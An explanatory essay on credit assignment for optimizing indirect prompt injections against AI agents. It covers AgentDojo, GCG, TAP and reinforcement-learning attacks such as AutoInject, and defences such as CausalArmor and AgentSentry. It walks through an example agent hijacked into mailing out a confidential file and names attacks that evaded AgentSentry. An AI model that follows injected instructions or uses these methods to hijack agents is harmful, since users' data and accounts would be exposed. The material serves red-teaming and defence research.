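# Credit assignment for prompt injections whose harm appears several agent steps later

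## Injected text, agent steps and the harm at the end

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker puts instructions in an email, web page, shared document or other material that the model will read while working for a user, and the model may follow them as if they came from that user. The attack has grown more serious with the spread of AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop of reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. A chatbot that follows planted instructions gives a bad answer, but an agent can also take harmful actions, such as sending the user's files to a stranger.

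More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models in a public competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped to analyse. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, they found at least one successful attack on every model.

An attacker who wants a better injection has to learn from attempts like these, and so does a tester who wants to find an agent's weaknesses first. Learning is hard when the harm comes late, because the agent goes through several rounds of reasoning and tool use between reading the planted text and the file leaving the user's account, and any of those rounds may go differently on the next run. This is a problem of credit assignment, the term in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward) for working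 out which earlier choices deserve credit or blame for a later outcome.

### The agent loop

A language model turns one text into another, and a surrounding program makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer it runs on and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing a folder's contents. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A step is one pass through this loop, made up of the model's reasoning, its action and the tool's result. A trajectory is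 the full sequence of steps from the user's request to the end of the task, and it can include hundreds of tool calls.

Outside text enters the prompt through a tool's reply. When a tool opens an email, for example, the body goes into the prompt, whoever wrote it. If the email carries an injection, this is the moment of exposure, because the injection is now in the agent's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The program labels each part of the prompt as system instruction, user request or tool output. But as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out, these labels are only markers within one continuous sequence, and the model processes planted instructions through the same mechanisms as genuine ones. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as the latest form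 of an old security problem, the failure to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data.

Injected text stays in the context once it enters. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, unchanged, so an email that enters at step 2 is still part of the input at step 30. It also remains in the input if the user then asks for something else in the same conversation. The model's own reasoning and tool calls go into the prompt too, so an injection can affect a late step in two ways. The model processes the planted text again, and it also processes the reasoning and actions that the text prompted earlier.

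The exception is compaction, in which Codex replaces the accumulated material with a shorter stand-in once a conversation passes a certain length. This may remove the injected wording but keep a plan that was based on it.

### Injections and jailbreaks

Many of the methods for automatically attacking language models come from work on jailbreaks. In NIST's (2025) taxonomy, a jailbreak is an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who may control only one piece of material that the agent might read. Security researchers call it indirect to distinguish it from a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions.

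An injection also has a narrower standard of success than a jailbreak. A jailbreak works if the model writes the forbidden text in any of many wordings, while an injection has to produce particular tool calls with the correct arguments. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) stress in *Learning to Inject* that a model can become more compliant in general without becoming more likely to make the right call. For example, the attack fails if an agent says it will forward a file but calls no tool, or if it calls the tool with a mistyped address.

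The attacker's job is easier in one respect, because searching files and sending email are ordinary work for an assistant and a model has no general reason to refuse them. These actions do harm only because the user did not ask for them, and the model has to infer that from context.

### A running example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the week's mail. The assistant can read mail, search and open the user's files, and write and send messages. One of the week's messages comes from an attacker and carries an injection, whose aim is to have a confidential file sent to an outside address. A successful attack might run like this:

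| Step | Agent's action | Tool's reply | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the week's messages | Senders and subject lines | Normal work |
| 2 | Opens the messages | Their full text, injection included | Exposure |
| 3 | Searches the user's files | A list of matching files | First deviating action |
| 4 | Selects one file and reads it | The file's contents | The agent holds the data |
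| 5 | Drafts a message with the contents | A saved draft | The data is ready to leave |
| 6 | Sends the message outside | Confirmation of sending | Final harm |

The first deviating action is the first action that serves the attacker's goal and not the user's. Here it is the file search, since summarizing mail doesn't require searching files. The search does no damage by itself. The final harm is the outcome the attacker wants. To see whether it occurred, a tester inspects the state of the environment after the run and checks whether a message with the file's contents was sent to the outside address.

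The example resembles cases that developers worry about. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which a user asks the company's browser agent to summarize unread mail and the agent forwards tax documents to an attacker. The company's automated testing also found a working attack in which the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Other attacks from the same testing took tens or even hundreds of steps, so the six-step example above is short.

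The attack can still fail after step 3. The search may return nothing useful. The agent may open the wrong file, or read the right one and then go back to the summary. The software may ask the user to confirm before any email goes out, a safeguard that OpenAI builds into its agents for certain consequential actions. The completion rate is the share of runs with a first deviating action that go on to the final harm. It may be low, and it may differ between two injections that trigger the file search equally often.

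### AgentDojo

Testing such attacks requires an environment with simulated mailboxes and bank accounts. Many researchers use AgentDojo, a public benchmark. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office workspace with mail, calendar and cloud storage; a Slack messaging service; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting has a state, which is a collection of data objects, such as an inbox, filled with invented content. The agent reads and changes the state through tools, 74 in total across the four settings.

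In AgentDojo, a user task is a request, such as counting the appointments on a given day, and an injection task is an attacker's goal, such as having a security code mailed to an outside address. The tester inserts the injection into placeholders in the data, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which the framework uses to pick placeholders that the agent will come across if it does the task properly. The agent is therefore almost certain to encounter the injection, which a real attacker cannot count on. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gave 629 test cases, and by 2026 Chen and colleagues were using 949.

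After a run, a short program written for that injection task inspects the environment and returns yes or no on whether the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred these fixed checks to having a language model judge how far the attack succeeded, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. The checks can also use the record of tool calls, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026).

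AgentDojo's attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met, so partial progress toward the harm doesn't count. In the running example, an agent that searched the files, opened the right one and stopped would score the same as an agent that ignored the injection.

One of the travel tasks requires the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. Against GPT-4o, the 2024 model that Debenedetti and colleagues examined most closely, the attack succeeded in 0% of cases, although the agent often carried out one of the two actions. A tester who counted the first deviating action as a success would have recorded frequent success on the same runs.

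Some AgentDojo tasks have no such gap. The injection tasks take between one and twenty steps, and in a one-step task the first deviating action and the final harm are the same event. The original benchmark also gives the agent a fresh context for each user task, so it cannot test an injection that takes effect only during a later request. Others have since added longer tasks. In one that NIST used, the agent must email the five largest files in the user's cloud drive to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent message, and then write to the user demanding money. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on models that screen an agent's actions, reports tests on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer workflows that require more planning along the way.

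### Searching for an injection

How an attacker or tester can search for an effective injection depends on their access to the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one made with little or no knowledge beyond the ability to send queries and see the responses. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Work on agents tends to define these terms by access to the model itself. Hofer and colleagues define white-box access as having the model's weights and being able to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. They define black-box access as receiving only text from the model. Their black-box attacker still knows the agent's tools and prompt format, which is more than NIST's definition allows.

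How much of the trajectory the searcher can observe also matters with an agent. In the running example, an outside attacker may learn only whether a message arrived, while the agent's developer can read every step. OpenAI gives its automated attacker the target agent's private reasoning, which the company does not disclose to outside users, and considers this an advantage over real adversaries.

Three methods of search recur in the research.

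*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding jailbreaks. GCG starts from a string of tokens, the short units of text that a model processes, and uses gradients to estimate which single-token replacements would make a chosen output more probable. It then tests a batch of those replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Computing the gradients requires white-box access to the model.

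**Tree search by an attacker model.** *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method that needs only black-box access. One language model writes several variants of an attack, and a judge discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The judge then scores the target's responses to the rest, and the best-scoring variants become the starting points for the next round.

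In reinforcement learning, a language model writes candidate injections, the tester tries them on the agent or a simulation of it, and each candidate earns a reward based on what happened. Training then adjusts the attacker model's weights so that it produces more text like the candidates that did better than the rest. The weights can therefore carry lessons from one attempt to the next, whereas TAP leaves its attacker model unchanged.

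GCG and TAP were both developed for jailbreaks, where success can be judged from one response, so using them on agents requires a new objective to optimize. Hofer and colleagues used GCG to raise the probability of a sentence in which the agent affirms that it will carry out the attacker's goal. In their version of TAP, the judge rates the agent's first response on a scale from 1 to 10. In the running example, both measurements would be taken at step 3, before the agent has opened a file and three steps before it sends the message.

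## What credit assignment means when one text precedes many steps

A score taken at step 3 helps a tester only if what happens at step 3 affects what happens at step 6. Reinforcement learning has long dealt with this problem, and its definitions help separate several questions about injections that are easy to confuse.

### The credit assignment problem

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. In 1961 Minsky observed that each success of a learning program follows from a vast number of internal decisions, and asked how to divide the credit among them. For example, when a chess program wins after forty moves, the result doesn't show which moves won the game. The problem is temporal when the decisions form a sequence and the outcome comes later. Richard Sutton's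 1984 dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, covers this case.

One response is to learn before the outcome arrives. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, contrasted two ways of training a predictor. The usual way compares each prediction with the actual outcome, while temporal-difference methods compare each prediction with the next one. If a chess program puts its chances of winning at 60% before a move and 30% after the opponent's reply, it can learn from the drop many moves before the game ends.

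Pignatelli and colleagues define credit assignment as estimating, from experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They formalize an assignment as a function that takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a number representing the action's influence. Researchers disagree about what that number should be. A common choice is the action value, the total reward expected after taking the action in that situation. Another is the advantage, the action value minus the total reward the agent would get on average from the same situation.

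An action can belong to a successful run and still deserve no credit. The survey illustrates this with a small game in which the first move alone decides the reward. A winning player goes on to make more moves, but they don't affect the result. Similarly, in the running example, once the agent has drafted a message containing the confidential file, sending it may be close to automatic. Step 6 would then complete the harm, although earlier steps had decided it.

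### Three questions about one attack

Suppose the attack in the running example works and the file leaves the account. Someone who wants to improve the injection will ask which of its words mattered. This is a question of structural credit assignment, which divides the credit for one action among its components. The injection is a single action by the attacker, and its components are its words. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* distinguishes this kind of credit assignment from the temporal kind.

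Someone who wants to know where the attack tends to stall will instead ask the temporal question of which agent steps carried the effect onward. The answer may not match the answer about words, because a phrase that reliably triggers the file search may do nothing to help the agent choose the right file.

An investigator will want to know whether the agent would have sent the file out without the injection. This question of causal attribution can have a clear answer even when the other two questions don't. For example, the agent might have had several routes to the file, so that no single step was necessary, and several phrases might each have been enough to make the agent send it.

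For a tester, the causal question about a whole run is the easiest of the three, because the tester controls the injection and can run the same task without it. An assistant summarizing mail will almost never send a confidential file to a particular stranger without the injection, so nearly all the harm in runs with the injection is due to it. A defender watching a live agent has a much harder problem, because the defender doesn't know which text, if any, is an injection, and can't let the agent send the file to see what happens. Defenders therefore tend to ask the causal question only about the action the agent is about to take.

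### Counterfactual tests in defences

*AttriGuard* (2026) describes the asymmetry that these defences rely on. The user's request is normally the main cause of the next tool call, with outside material supplying evidence and details, but in an attack the outside material becomes the decisive cause.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure this by deletion. When the agent proposes an action Y, their software computes how much less likely Y becomes if one piece X is missing from the context C:

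$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

It does this once for the user's request and once for each tool result. Suppose that in the running example the model gives the outgoing message a probability of 0.5, which falls to 0.4 without the user's request and to 0.001 without the attacker's email. The request then scores about 0.2 and the email about 6.2. By default, any tool result that scores higher than the request triggers a repair. A second model removes the instructions from that tool result, the software blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, and the agent chooses its action again. Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities that the formula needs, so the software computes the scores using a smaller open model in place of the agent.

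CausalArmor runs the test only before privileged actions, such as writing, sending and executing code, and does not check searches or reads. In the running example, the agent would still search the files and open one, and the defence would intervene at the drafting or sending step. A tester who counted file searches would therefore conclude that CausalArmor had no effect.

Deleting one piece at a time also has a weakness in long runs, because the agent's earlier reasoning stays in the context and may contain a plan to send the file. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this. On average across their models and attacks, 0.29% of attacks succeeded when the earlier reasoning was blanked and 1.75% when it was kept. Earlier reasoning could also distort the score. If it keeps the probability of sending at 0.3 after the email is deleted, the email's score drops from 6.2 to 0.5. Two copies of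 an injection could also hide each other, since deleting one leaves the other in place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread influence over several pieces of text. They think this would be hard, because instructions tend to concentrate their influence in a few places, and they suggest scoring groups of pieces together. They describe their notion of cause as operational, meaning influence under deletion, rather than a full causal model.

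*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deletes less and tests more often. After every tool reply, its software saves the agent's state and replays the next step without executing anything. For the central comparison, it keeps the user's request fixed and removes from the outside material only the parts that try to direct the agent. If the agent no longer proposes the same tool call with the same arguments, the call depended on those parts. Two further replays replace the user's request with a fixed question about whether the outside material is trying to take control. These help to locate the parts to remove and provide a second signal.

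In one of their traces, the test picks out a single step. The user wanted to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an injection aimed at the user's unread mail. After the first two tool replies, the agent proposed looking up a contact and creating the event. The extra replays had already exposed the injection, but both proposals survived the stripping, so the software allowed them. After the third reply, the agent proposed reading the unread mail. That proposal did not survive, so the software blocked it, and the agent then finished scheduling the lunch.

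Kim and colleagues measured attack success near zero for CausalArmor on AgentDojo, but Zhang and colleagues measured averages of 12% to 13% on three models, counting only attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. For their own system, AgentSentry, they measured no successes in 949 attacks per model. Neither figure for CausalArmor should count as its true rate, because Zhang and colleagues used different models and some different attack wordings, and were testing a competitor to AgentSentry. They also found that CausalArmor intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks. A plausible reason is that deleting a whole tool result removes facts along with instructions. For example, if the user asks the agent to email a colleague the figures in a report, the report strongly influences the message, as it should.

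AgentSentry's protection weakened as the effect took longer to appear. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks in which the injected material had to persist over horizons of 3 to 24, either in the context, in the agent's memory or spread over several sources. Eleven succeeded. Half of the attacks were meant to make the agent send an authorized message to the right person but fill it with material it should not have collected. Comparing one pending action at a time rarely exposes such an attack, because the final call looks correct. AgentSentry also tracks how its scores change over three successive tool replies. When the team switched this tracking off, successes among these 48 attacks rose from 7 to 43.

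In a separate set of attacks designed to evade AgentSentry, 19 worked on the undefended agent and two of those got past the defence. Both planted a false but plausible recipient in the data and contained no instruction, so stripping out instructions can't stop them.

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) consider the whole path in *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks*. In their example, a user asks an agent to react to an issue on GitLab, a code-sharing site, and a hidden instruction on the page leads the agent over several steps to create an access token and send it to the attacker. Their system builds a graph of the run, looks for a path from the outside content to the harmful action, and checks whether the attack would have happened without the injection. This is closer to the investigator's question. Testing one pending action only partly answers that question, because an action can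 depend on an injection without leading to harm, and a harmless-looking action can make the harm possible.

### The objective and its gradient

An attacker or tester who wants a better injection needs something to maximize. Write x for the injection and τ for a trajectory. Let H(τ) be 1 if the check after the run finds the final harm, and 0 otherwise. The natural objective is the expected final harm over all the trajectories that the agent might take:

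$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}[H(\tau)] = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x)\, H(\tau)$$

This is the attack success rate that a tester would measure over an unlimited number of runs, counting final harm and not deviation.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of terms. Write $a_t$ for the agent's output at step t (its reasoning and action), $o_t$ for the tool's reply and $h_t$ for everything in the context before step t except the injection itself. Then

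$$P(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t, x)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, x)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, and p describes everything outside the model, including the mailbox and the file search.

Text consists of separate tokens, so J has no derivative with respect to x. A continuous relaxation gets around this. The model converts each token into a vector of numbers before processing it, and the relaxation lets x be any sequence of such vectors, including ones that match no real token. The derivation then uses the identity ∇P = P ∇log P. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and every term that doesn't depend on x drops out. Suppose for now that the environment terms are among those that drop out. If the injection enters the context with the tool reply at step e, what remains is

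$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ H(\tau) \sum_{t=e+1}^{T} \nabla_x \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, x) \right]$$

The gradient is the expected value of the product of the final harm and a sum over all the steps after exposure. Each term in the sum is the direction to change the injection to make the agent's output at that step more likely. In the running example, exposure happens at step 2, so the sum has four terms, for the search, the reading, the drafting and the sending.

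The formula has the same form as the policy gradient in reinforcement learning, but it is used to change the acting model's input while the weights stay fixed. All four terms are derivatives with respect to the same text, so adjusting the injection for step 4 also changes its effect on step 3.

The formula gives all four steps in a run the same weight if the run ends in harm, and zero if it doesn't. Steps differ only in the average over many runs. If the agent's choice at some step doesn't affect the chance of harm, that step's contribution averages out to zero, as those of the later moves in the survey's game would. In a small sample, such a step still adds noise.

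The environment terms drop out when the injection affects the tools' replies only through the agent's actions. A file search returns the same files for a given query whether or not the context contains an injection. The reply that delivers the attacker's email contains x, but an ordinary mailbox copies the text unchanged, so there is no probability to differentiate.

They don't drop out when something in the environment reads the injection and reacts to it. A spam filter does this, and so does a retriever, a program that picks out documents whose content fits a query. CausalArmor's second model, which rewrites suspicious tool results, is another case. The gradient then has an additional part,

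$$\mathbb{E}\left[ H(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_x \log p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, x) \right]$$

and leaving it out can point the search in the wrong direction. Suppose a filter lets an injection through 80% of the time and the harm follows in 10% of those runs, for an overall rate of 8%. A rewording that raises the 10% to 20% looks like an improvement. If the filter now lets the text through only 20% of the time, the overall rate has fallen to 4%. A benchmark that places the injection where the agent is almost certain to read it, as AgentDojo does, won't reveal the loss.

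### Whether delay is the difficulty

A tester who records only how each run ended chooses an injection x, waits for the run to finish, and writes down 1 if the harm occurred or 0 if it didn't. The chance of a 1 is J(x), whatever happens in between. So for this tester, the delay itself isn't quite what makes late harms hard to optimize for.

An attack that causes harm in the agent's first action after exposure and one that takes thirty steps to cause harm can both succeed in about one run in a hundred. Any method that learns only from whether each run ended in harm will do equally well on both, given the same number of runs. In both cases, each run is a one-shot choice with a random reward, which reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit problem.

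Delay matters indirectly. More steps usually mean more chances to fail, so the attack succeeds less often. If each of the four steps after exposure goes the attacker's way half the time, given that the earlier ones did, the harm occurs in about 6% of runs. With ten such steps, it occurs in about 0.1%. Variation in the steps also makes any single result a poor guide to the injection's quality, and longer runs take more compute. Delay alone does not make the harm rarer or a single result less informative. If an agent that has begun the file search always completes the remaining steps, those steps only add compute.

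Temporal credit assignment becomes a problem when the tester starts to use what happens inside the run, which can provide more information than a final score of zero. Suppose the tester estimated the chance of final harm at each point and found that it was 5% at exposure, 20% after the search and 60% once the agent had read the right file. The differences between successive estimates, much as in Sutton's method, would show which steps had moved the attack forward, even in runs that ended without harm. But the tester needs a way to make these estimates, and if they give too much weight to the search, the tester will end up with injections that are good at starting searches, whether or not they lead to harm.

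The gradient formula is an intermediate case. It includes the derivative of each of the agent's outputs, but it uses only one score, given at the end. Extra steps therefore add terms and noise to the sum without adding information about which steps helped.

Ordinary prompt optimization involves the same trade-off. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, tune the prompts of several language models that work on a problem together over several rounds and receive one score at the end. Each model uses the same prompt in every round, so one text affects the result at many points, as an injection does. They argue that feedback can't be matched to particular rounds from the final score alone, so they add a summary of the work after each round and have a language model grade it as the temporal credit. This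 grade can be used to single out a weak round, but it measures how good the summary looks to the grader, which may differ from how much the round affected the final score.

### AutoInject's formal problem

AutoInject, the reinforcement learning method that Chen and colleagues developed, is a clear example of the one-shot view, although its description uses the vocabulary of sequential decisions. Its attacker model writes only the end of the injection, a suffix that follows a fixed instruction. The formal problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning:

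| Element | In AutoInject | In the target agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| State | The attacker's goal, the user's task and the tokens written so far | The context and the condition of the mailbox and files |
| Action | The next token of the suffix | The agent's reasoning and tool call |
| Transition | Adding the token to the text | The tool's reply |
| End of episode | The suffix is complete | The agent gives its final answer |

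Only the middle column belongs to the formal problem. The agent's whole run, including its tool calls, happens after the episode's last action and determines the reward for the finished suffix. A "timestep" in this problem is a position in the text. Transitions are deterministic because adding a known token to a known text has only one possible result. The randomness of the agent and its tools affects only the reward.

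This changes what the learning algorithm has to differentiate. Leaving aside the refinements of AutoInject's actual training method, the basic gradient for the attacker model's weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_k \mid g, c, x_{<k}) \right]$$

where R is the reward, $x_k$ is the k-th token of the suffix, g is the attacker's goal and c is the user's task. The sum runs over the tokens of the suffix, and the agent's steps don't appear in it. The method therefore works without access to the agent's weights, and a filter or retriever in the environment causes no trouble, because its effect is already in R.

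The remaining credit problem is identifying which words of a suffix mattered. The formula doesn't do this within a single attempt, because it gives every token of the suffix the same reward. It also doesn't show where in the agent's run a failed attack broke down. Chen and colleagues add a denser reward to help with the many attempts that fail, but they compute it by comparing the texts of two suffixes, not from the agent's intermediate steps.

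### Multi-turn jailbreaks

Temporal credit applies more directly when the attacker acts repeatedly. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker writes a new message after each of the target model's replies. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen et al., 2026) studies attacker models trained by reinforcement learning to do this. Earlier methods gave every message in a conversation the same score, based on how the conversation ended.

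To test how much each message contributed to the outcome, He and colleagues removed one earlier message and its reply from a finished conversation, kept the attacker's last message unchanged, and had the target answer again. In successful attacks, removing a message made the final answer safe in 47.1% of cases. The other 52.9% of messages were redundant by this measure, although the earlier training methods would have rewarded them as much as the others. In failed attacks, 94.1% of removals left the answer safe, and 5.9% made it harmful, so those messages had hindered the attack.

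Their method, TRACE, uses these differences in training. In a successful conversation, a message gets more credit the more its removal reduces the harmfulness of the final answer. In failed conversations, TRACE instead penalizes messages that stray from the topic or whose harmfulness is unusual for that stage of a successful attack. It also penalizes any message that provokes a refusal. TRACE raised the attack success rate, the share of final answers that a judge rates as harmful, by about 25% in relative terms over the best earlier reinforcement learning method.

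The removal test also has limits. It removes one message at a time, so two messages that could each have the same effect will both look redundant. It also leaves later messages unchanged, even though the attacker wrote them in response to the removed part.

These results don't carry over directly to injections, because the agent chooses the steps after exposure. An attacker who finds that the third message of a jailbreak was useless can write a different third message. A tester who finds that an injection usually fails at step 4 can change only the text that the agent read at step 2, and that change may alter step 3 as well. Removing a step is also harder to interpret in an agent's run. Removing one exchange from a jailbreak still leaves a conversation, but an agent that never opened the file at step 4 has nothing to put into the message at step 5.

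Some injection attacks are closer to the multi-turn case. In DoomArena, a second benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, the attacker is a language model that follows the conversation between user and agent and rewrites the planted material as it goes. Because this attacker acts many times in a run, a tester can ask what each rewrite contributed, whereas an attacker who sends only one email has a single action to credit.

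## Random tool outputs and sampled responses

The same injected email can lead to harm in one run and an ordinary summary in the next. The result depends on the text the model samples, the replies its tools return, and the user's task and data, which the attacker doesn't know in advance.

### Sources of variation

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the program running it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, but runs can still differ because rounding errors and the way servers group requests into batches change some tokens.

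One changed token can alter the rest of a run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks, with no attacker involved. Two runs of the same task typically began to differ within the first 1% of their text. In one pair at temperature zero, the model's reasoning matched for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run searched a single file and failed to fix the bug, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed it. In the running example, a difference like this at step 3 could change the agent's search terms, and so the files it can choose from at step 4.

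Bjarnason and colleagues expect more variation in longer tasks, because each step builds on earlier differences. The agent's path plausibly does vary more, but the variance of the final result, J(1 − J), depends only on the success rate J.

Tool outputs also vary between runs because new mail arrives, a website changes, a search service reorders its results, or a request times out. AgentDojo starts each run from the same stored data, so its tool outputs vary less than those of a live mailbox.

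The user's task is a third source of uncertainty. Running the same task more times averages out the first two kinds of variation, but it doesn't show how the injection would perform if the user had asked for something else. Hofer and colleagues therefore distinguish single-task attacks, tuned to one known request and its data, from universal attacks, tuned on a sample of tasks in the hope that they will work on others.

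Some attacks carry over to new tasks and settings much better than others. NIST staff and British colleagues developed attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting and tested them on the rest. Their best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. By contrast, Hofer and colleagues tuned universal TAP attacks against GPT-5 without using the travel setting, and the attacks never succeeded there.

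### Gradients through a sampled action

Software normally computes a gradient by tracing the output back through every calculation to the input. This requires small changes in the input to produce small changes in the output, which fails at two points in an agent's step. First, a slight change to the injection slightly changes the probability of each tool call, but the sampled call either stays the same or becomes a different one. Second, the tool runs outside the model, and a tool such as file search can't return results halfway between those for two queries.

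There are two ways round this. One is a score-function estimate, which *DiCE* (2018), a paper on gradient estimation, presents as the option when the function's own gradient is unavailable or doesn't exist. The gradient formula in the previous section is of this kind. In practice, a tester runs the agent K times with the same injection and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( H(\tau_i) - b_i \right) \sum_{t=e+1}^{T_i} \nabla_x \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}, x)$$

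The tester needs only the outcome of each run and the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions, so the tools and the final check don't have to be differentiable. The baseline $b_i$, often the average outcome of the other runs, reduces the noise in the estimate. As long as the tools don't react to the injection itself, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many batches of runs approaches the true gradient.

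A single batch may be nearly useless, though. If the attack succeeds in 1% of runs, a batch of 50 contains no success about 60% of the time. The average outcome of the other runs is then zero too, so the estimate is zero and gives the tester no information about how to change the text. Even when a batch contains a success, the estimate is noisy because every step of the successful run gets the same credit.

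AutoInject uses the same kind of estimate to update the weights of its attacker model. Chen and colleagues sample a group of suffixes for the same task, subtract the group's average reward from each suffix's reward and divide by the standard deviation. Here too, a group in which every suffix earns the same reward gives no direction for the update. Dividing by the standard deviation also means the update is no longer strictly unbiased.

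Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, used score-function gradients for jailbreaks, with a judge's score of the whole response as the reward. Their attack succeeded on 73% of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, compared with 35% for ordinary GCG, which raises the probability of a fixed affirmative opening. Adding one random response to the fixed opening left the success rate almost unchanged, at 36%, so the improvement didn't come from unbiased sampling. The large gains came when they also included the most likely harmful response found so far and the model's most likely response overall. They chose informative responses because random ones would rarely have been harmful early in the search.

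The other way round the problem is to fix a trajectory in advance. The tester takes a run that ended in harm, keeps its actions $a^*_t$ and its contexts $h^*_t$ as recorded, and adjusts the injection to maximize

$$L(x) = \sum_{t=e+1}^{T} \log \pi(a^*_t \mid h^*_t, x)$$

Scoring doesn't sample from the agent or run any tools, so the same injection always gets the same score, apart from rounding differences. Every candidate gets a usable score, even one that would almost never cause harm in a live run.

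Maximizing L would also maximize J if the recorded run were the only route to the harm, but there are usually many. Suppose an injection succeeds 5% of the time, 0.1% by the recorded route and 4.9% by all the others. A rewording that doubles the recorded route to 0.2% but cuts the others to 3.8% improves L and lowers the success rate to 4%. The recording also stops being a guide once the live agent acts differently. If the live agent searches for a different word at step 3, the results may not include the file that the recorded agent opened at step 4.

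The fixed opening used in GCG is a very short trajectory of this kind and can fail in the same way. Geisler and colleagues found a prompt that made Gemma 1.1 7B more than 60% likely to start with the desired affirmation, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. They describe the fixed opening as a biased special case of their estimator, in which the sampler always returns the same response and the reward is always 1.

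The same trade-off arises in work on improving agents. *Learn to Memorize* (2025), a paper on training the memory of language model agents, says that stored trajectories require fewer resources and can be reused, but are subject to distribution shift because the agent being trained no longer behaves like the one that produced them. Sampling new trajectories during training reduces this mismatch.

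Replay is safer for the part of the run before the agent encounters the injection, because nothing in that part depends on it. In a test described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 agent trajectories, replayed each from the point of injection, and set attack goals that the agent could accomplish in one turn. This leaves little time for the live run to drift from the recording. The report warns that replaying a trajectory on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. A single recorded beginning also covers only one of the situations in which the agent might encounter the injection.

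### How many runs a comparison takes

Low success rates are realistic. In the public competition described earlier, an attempt succeeded only if it both produced the harmful action and concealed it. Of about 271,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports rates between 0.5% and 8.5% for individual models.

If an injection succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the chance of at least one success in n runs is $1 - (1-p)^n$. At p = 1%, a tester needs about 298 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Six runs without a success rule out very little, because an injection that works 39% of the time would still fail all six about one time in twenty.

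Comparing two injections' success rates takes more runs than finding one success. Suppose one injection succeeds 5% of the time and the other 10%. To detect the difference with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 435 runs of each. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each, even though the better injection again succeeds twice as often.

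These numbers explain much of the appeal of a fixed target. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, GCG ran for 800 steps and considered 256 candidates at each, or about 205,000 in all. Testing every candidate 435 times would take 89 million agent runs. A more efficient search would drop weak candidates early but still need a great many runs to detect small improvements in a rare outcome.

### Selecting lucky injections

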